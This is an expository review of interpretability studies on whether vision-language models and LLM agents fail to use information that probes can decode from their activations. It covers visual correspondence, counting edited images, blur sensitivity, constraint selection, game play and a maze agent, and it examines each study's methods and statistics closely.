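A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. Its image encoder divides a picture into patches and produces an activation for each one. A small network called the projector converts these activations into the format of a language model's word vectors, and the language model processes them along with the question. The encoder is usually trained separately beforehand, so researchers can detach it, read the answer from its activations, and compare the score with the full model's. A text-only language model cannot be split this way, because the same layers hold the information and produce the answer.

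### Encoders that outperform the full model

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared four vision encoders with full models that joined each encoder to the language model Vicuna v1.5. They report that training the full models changed only the projector, so the encoder was the same in both tests. Their six tasks depend on what the picture shows and need no background knowledge. In three of them, one picture has a marked point, and the task is to find the matching point among four labelled A to D in another picture. Depending on the task, the match is the same spot in different light (low-level matching), the same part of another animal or car (semantic correspondence), or a part with the same function, such as a handle (object affordance).

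To read an answer from the encoder on these three tasks, the researchers compared the activation at the marked point with those at the four options and picked the most similar option. They trained a readout only for depth, on a separate set of images. The table gives accuracy for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone.

| Task | Guessing | Encoder | Full model | Full model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
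| Low-level matching | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Semantic correspondence | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Object affordance | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Which of two objects is closer | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Which of two pictures matches a style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Which picture shows a different object | 25–33% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

Averaged over the four encoders, the full model scored lower than the encoder alone by 15 points on semantic correspondence and 45 points on low-level matching, with the other tasks in between. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks but never produced the best full model. Fu and colleagues found similar drops in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoder for use with the language model. The models chose each answer letter about as often when given a blank picture as when given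 the real one.

The information reaches the language model. The same readouts worked about as well on the image activations after the projector and in most of the language model's layers, although some scores fell in the last layer.

Fu and colleagues show that the activations at the right points contain the answer in a simple form, but the comparison still favours the encoder. Its readout is given the positions of the points and a rule for comparing them, whereas the full model has to find the letters in the picture, connect them with the question and work out what to compare. *DepthLM* (2026), which trains vision-language models to estimate distances, attributes the difficulty partly to linking a question to a particular pixel.

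Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, examined what information about a picture is available to the words of a question. In an attention layer, every position stores a value, which is the content that other positions copy. The picture normally comes before the question, so its values cannot depend on the question. The researchers used these values to outline objects, match points between pictures and track objects through videos.

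In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, the best values did better on all six tests than the encoder output that enters the language model. For example, the score for matching object parts rose from 36.9 to 46.1. The language model therefore refines the visual information, though part of the improvement comes from picking the best of many attention heads and layers. The encoder before tuning for LLaVA-OneVision still beat the best values on three of the four tests of outlining objects, so the tuning seems to have removed some visual detail.

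They also report that in 33.3% of art-style questions, the language model contains the right information but does not output it. These questions have two options, so if a model got half the questions wrong, replacing the probe with a coin toss would still give the right answer to half of those, or 25% of all questions. The amount by which the 33.3% exceeds such a baseline is a better measure of lost answers than the full 33.3%.

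### A language model that repairs weak features

Other evidence suggests that language models do not generally neglect visual input. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, tested whether LLaVA-type models could identify parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear. They applied the logit lens to the image patches showing the part and recorded how high its name ranked. They then blocked attention from those patches to the rest of the picture, so the model had to identify the ear without attending to the rest of the cat.

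Blocking this attention in both the encoder and the language model made the scores fall sharply. Blocking it only in the language model made little difference, because the encoder had already used the context. With attention blocked only in the encoder, the scores recovered most of the way, which means the language model had gathered the missing context itself.

The language model can thus repair visual features that the encoder represents poorly. But the experiment measures what is readable at the image positions, not whether the model answers questions correctly, so a repaired feature could still have no effect on an answer. Naming an ear is also closer to what a language model is trained to do than matching two unnamed points, which may be why Fu and colleagues found much less success.

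### Three-legged ostriches

Pictures that contradict expectations can show whether a model's answer comes from the image or from learned expectations. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used pairs of pictures such as a normal ostrich and one edited to have three legs. On 197 pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures and 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 pairs where it counted the normal picture correctly, it gave the same number for the edited one.

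The researchers trained a non-linear probe at every layer to read the count, from 1 to 9, at the last position of the prompt. They used only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate on held-out examples. For edited pictures where the model had given the expected number, the probe at some intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above one half in 49.8% of cases. The figure was 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Counting a success at any of these layers introduces the hindsight problem, but having nine possible answers and requiring accurate probes reduce it.

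Next, they measured how far each edit moved the probe's score towards the true count and how far it moved the model's own logits in the same direction. In layers 12 to 23, an increase of one standard deviation in the probe's shift went with an increase of only 0.12 in the logits' shift. In layers 24 to 35, the increase was 0.88. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-v1.6 showed the same late rise. Some of this rise is unavoidable, because the readout computes the logits from the last layer, so an accurate probe there has to agree with the output.

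To test for causal effects, Zhou and colleagues used activation patching on the 3-billion-parameter model. They copied the activation at the last prompt position from the run on the edited picture into the run on the normal picture. The table gives the average change in the logit difference (the true count's logit minus the expected count's logit).

| Place of the replacement | Change in the logit difference |
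|---|---|
| Before layer 27 | 0.067 |
| After the attention part of layer 27 | 0.227 |
| After layer 27 | 0.223 |
| Last layer | 0.301 |

Replacing the activation at the last layer gives the same output as running the model on the edited picture, so 0.301 is the edit's full average effect. Three quarters of that effect is present after layer 27, where attention apparently brings the new count to the position that produces the answer. Earlier replacements may have little effect because later attention layers still copy from the normal picture, as in the vision transformer that counted squares. The experiment therefore shows when the useful signal arrives, but it is weaker evidence that the model discards a count it already had.

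The signal that arrives is also small. A change of 0.301 raises the odds of the true count against the expected one by only about a third, which is seldom enough to overcome a strong expectation. The third leg does affect the output, but it is outweighed, in the sense used for the bird classifier.

### Answers that survive blurring

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether ordinary benchmarks penalise a model for neglecting detail. They blurred the images in twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until no outlines were visible, and counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every step. On RePOPE, which asks whether an object is present, about half the answers never changed, and more than 90% of these were correct.

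A model that uses the picture properly could produce much of this result. It should answer no when a sharp picture contains no dog, and it has no reason to change that answer when the picture is blurred. If the correct answer to half the questions is no, half of the model's answers could stay the same for this reason. Reporting the yes answers separately would be more informative, since a model should not remain confident that there is a dog when nothing is recognisable.

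Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred only the region that a question concerns. For each question, Zhang compared the model's probabilities for the next word before and after blurring:

VSI = Σ p(w) · log [ p(w) / p′(w) ]

where *p(w)* is the probability of word *w* with the clean picture and *p′(w)* the probability with the blurred one. The index is zero if nothing changes. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of questions had an index below 0.05. When Zhang blurred the whole picture in a test on Qwen3-VL-8B, only 6% did, so the model was responding to the picture in general.

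Zhang then took 83 questions for which Qwen3-VL's index was below 0.05. Probes on the six models' own encoders distinguished clean from blurred pictures with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the models' most probable answer changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. The difference between the two figures was 66 to 71 percentage points in every model.

The size of this gap is misleading. Zhang chose the questions because one model's output hardly moved on them, so that model was almost certain to change few answers. The other models were likely to change few as well, because the index was correlated across models. The two rates also have different baselines: a probe that guesses is right 50% of the time, while a model unaffected by the blur changes 0% of its answers. Even if the encoder had kept no trace of the blur, the gap would have been roughly 39 to 48 points. Only the probe's margin over guessing,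 22 to 29 points, is evidence that the encoder represents the blur.

A model can also register a blur without having a reason to change its answer, because a slightly blurred dog is still a dog. On POPE, another test of whether objects are present, Qwen3-VL was wrong on 10.5% of the fifth of questions with the lowest index, where its answers were least sensitive, and on none of the fifth with the highest. On MMVP, a test of basic visual distinctions, the order reversed, with error rates of 15% in the lowest fifth and 25% in the highest. The index detected errors best for Qwen2.5-VL-32B on mathematics and science questions, with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.87, but these results rest on only 34 and 46 questions. The model's ordinary confidence was the best signal of errors in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and perceptual benchmark.

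### Correct facts, wrong combination

Some questions require a model to combine many facts from one picture. Dai, Wang and Xie (*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, 2026) showed models a grid of cards, each giving an item's cost, weight, colour, type and compatibility with other items. When the grid had eight cards, the model had to choose three that stayed within the budgets and met all the other conditions.

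Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly when shown them one at a time, yet only 19.75% of its selections from eight cards were valid. Giving it the same facts as text raised this to 33.5%, so poor vision explains only part of the failure. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered every question about the individual cards correctly from the full grid in 362 of 400 cases, but only 5.8% of its selections in those cases were valid, so difficulty reading a crowded grid does not explain the failure either. If there is one valid set, choosing three of the eight cards at random would find it 1.8% of the time. The same model scored 99.75% with two cards, but the task was then to select both, so it had no choice to make.

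The models could usually find the right cards when the prompt described them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so in 97.5% of cases. Dai and colleagues then kept one kind of condition at a time:

| Conditions in force | Valid selections, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|
| Colour and type only | 95.25% |
| Cost and weight only | 49.5% |
| Compatibility only | 29.75% |
| All | 13.25% |

Multiplying the first three rates gives 14%, close to the score with all conditions. The comparison is rough because dropping conditions makes more selections valid, but separate weaknesses in adding up costs and checking compatibility could explain the score with all conditions, without any further difficulty in combining them. The same pattern appeared when four models had to find the cheapest route through a network. They read every isolated connection correctly, but found the route in only 13% to 43% of cases when the picture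 had sixteen connections.

These results do not show that the models computed an answer and then failed to use it. A card's price is part of the input, but the model may never have computed the total for three cards. Probes provide more direct evidence, since Dai and colleagues could decode information about which cards belonged to the solution before the model began its answer. Replacing activations with ones from a clean run also corrected some failures, but this does not prove that the original run contained a complete answer, because a late replacement can supply one.

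### Pictures described in words

In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) tested whether a vision-language model uses its visual training when a text describes a shape. They used short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums. The model had to count each kind of shape, either from the drawing or from the program, which lists the end points of every line in shuffled order.

One study compared Qwen2.5 and Mistral Nemo with Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, which are versions of those language models trained on images. The vision-language models did well when given the drawing. When given the program as text, they did about as badly as the text-only originals, even with worked examples and written reasoning. Probes found no more visual structure in their activations than in those of the originals, although they found more in both than in networks with random weights. The visual information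 was therefore mostly missing, rather than just unused, when the input was text.

Singh and colleagues partly corrected this by self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own activations. One copy of Qwen2.5-VL, the teacher, receives the drawing, and another copy, the student, receives only the program. Training brings the student's inner activations closer to the teacher's. The student received neither the question nor the correct counts during training, but it still became substantially better at counting shapes from programs, including programs more complex than those it had trained on.

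### Agents in simple games

An agent has to turn an estimate of its situation into an action. In a simple enough game, researchers can decode the estimate, calculate the best action given that estimate, and compare that action with the one the agent takes.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play repeated games with two actions, A and B. The prompt gave the payoffs and all previous moves. The opponent chose A with a fixed probability that the model had to infer. A linear probe on a middle layer, at the last position of the prompt, estimated this probability more accurately than the model did when asked to state it. The best action given the estimate is the one with the highest value of

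Σ b(a′) · u(a, a′)

where *b(a′)* is the decoded probability that the opponent plays *a′* and *u(a, a′)* is the payoff from answering it with *a*. Suppose that A pays 8 against A and 1 against B, while B pays 3 and 5. If the probe indicates a 70% chance that the opponent plays A, then A is worth 5.9 on average and B only 3.6.

In about 95% of 1,000 games, the best action given the decoded estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. For Llama, always taking that action would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement. Llama's own play closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play.

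Sobotka and colleagues scored a model's play by the probabilities it gave to both actions, so a model that gave the better action a probability of 99% would have earned slightly less than one that always took it. The 95% is therefore not the share of games in which the models chose the wrong action. Sobotka and colleagues report that the models still fell short when scored by their most probable action.

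The model's failure to use its estimate of the opponent also cannot explain all of the loss. Because the researchers drew the payoffs at random, in about half of the games one action is better whatever the opponent does. A model that plays the worse action in those games has failed to compare payoffs, and its estimate of the opponent is irrelevant. The estimate is little more than a tally of the opponent's past moves, and a linear predictor that used the visible history came close to the probe's accuracy.

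The model played poorly partly because it preferred the letter A. When A was the better action, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9. When B was better, the model gave B a much lower and more variable probability. When the researchers swapped the labels, the preference stayed with the letter rather than the action. This preference works like the badly placed threshold that made a small Qwen model answer YES to everything.

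Editing the decoded estimate had a limited effect. When Sobotka and colleagues steered the activations towards another opponent strategy, the models' action probabilities moved closer to those they showed against a real opponent of that kind in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In a poker game, gpt-oss stayed near 50%. Writing the decoded estimate into the prompt changed the actions more and reduced the preference for A, but it did not reliably raise payoffs. It should have done so if the only problem was that the estimate failed to reach the output, so the models probably also have trouble calculating with it. In GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely closed with two actions and reopened with three.

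### An agent in a maze

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b in a small maze drawn as text, where the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Probes estimated the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The researchers combined these estimates into a probability for each of 142 possible states.

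They did not assume that the agent wanted to reach the goal. Instead they inferred a value *g* for every state from the agent's own moves, so that moves it made often led to states with high values. The belief-action gap for a move *a* is

R = max_a′ E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

where *T(s, a)* is the state that the move leads to and E averages over the decoded probabilities of the current state *s*. For example, suppose the probes give one cell a probability of 75% and another 25%. Moving up leads to values of 4 and 0, or 3 on average, while moving right leads to 2 and 4, or 2.5 on average. An agent that moves right has a gap of 0.5.

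Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the agent had to move at once and 0.268 after it had written out its reasoning. The probes' estimates were less precise after the reasoning, with accuracy for the exact position falling from 34.8% to 13.1% on states absent from their training data. The greater consistency therefore did not come from a more precise decodable estimate of the situation.

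The drop in the gap is hard to interpret because Okcu and colleagues fitted separate values for the two conditions, and the two sets may not be on the same scale. The values also predicted the agent's moves poorly. On held-out states, they predicted 29.2% of moves correctly before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. If a move departs from these values, the values may simply be wrong.

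The agent's answers to direct questions are easier to interpret. In three cases described in the paper, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. The researchers also repeatedly forced the model to name a move while it was reasoning, and recorded 682 changes in its preference. Only 14 of these changes coincided with any of its six reports about the current situation switching from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

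They also tried to change the chosen move. The table gives results for edits to the activations at the last twelve tokens of reasoning.

| Edit | Changed to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Adding a direction associated with the move | 3.6% |
| Adding a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replacing a few directions with another run's | 0% |
| Replacing the whole activation, best layer | 20.8% |

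Editing the written reasoning worked far better than editing activations. Adding a sentence that claimed the second-choice move was right made the model switch to it every time if its probability for the move it made without the edit was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases if that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. The activation edits may have had less effect because they left the earlier reasoning intact, so later layers could still use it. They also targeted the move, not the agent's estimate of its position, so they do not test whether the agent uses that estimate.

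### Which remedies carry over to new tasks

Fu and colleagues first tried to improve performance by putting up to ten trainable vectors in front of the question, which made little difference. They then trained the encoder, the projector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of weights each time. Training the language model gave the largest gain on most tasks. It also reduced the preference for certain letters the most, and it increased attention to the marked points. They tested each model on the task it was trained for, so it may have learned that task's rule without getting better at using visual information in general.

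The other gains from training have a similar limit. Zhou and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on edited pictures from 11.6% to 65.2% by training it on pairs of the same kind. *DepthLM*, trained on ordinary text answers, was more than twice as accurate as most advanced vision-language models at estimating distances, but that was also the task it had trained on. The gain from self-distillation extended somewhat beyond the training task, because the student never trained on the counting question. But the test still involved only rectangles and trapeziums, and the method requires a picture for every training text.

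Remedies that involve no training cannot work by teaching the model the test task. Liu, Kamath and colleagues put a short text before the picture so that the image activations could depend on it. This improved the activations on three visual tasks, but they did not measure the model's answers. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) highlights the parts of a picture that receive attention in the deeper layers and masks others. This made answers more accurate in models from four families, LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL. Among these remedies, it is the best evidence that some of the unused visual information can be recovered without teaching the model the task.
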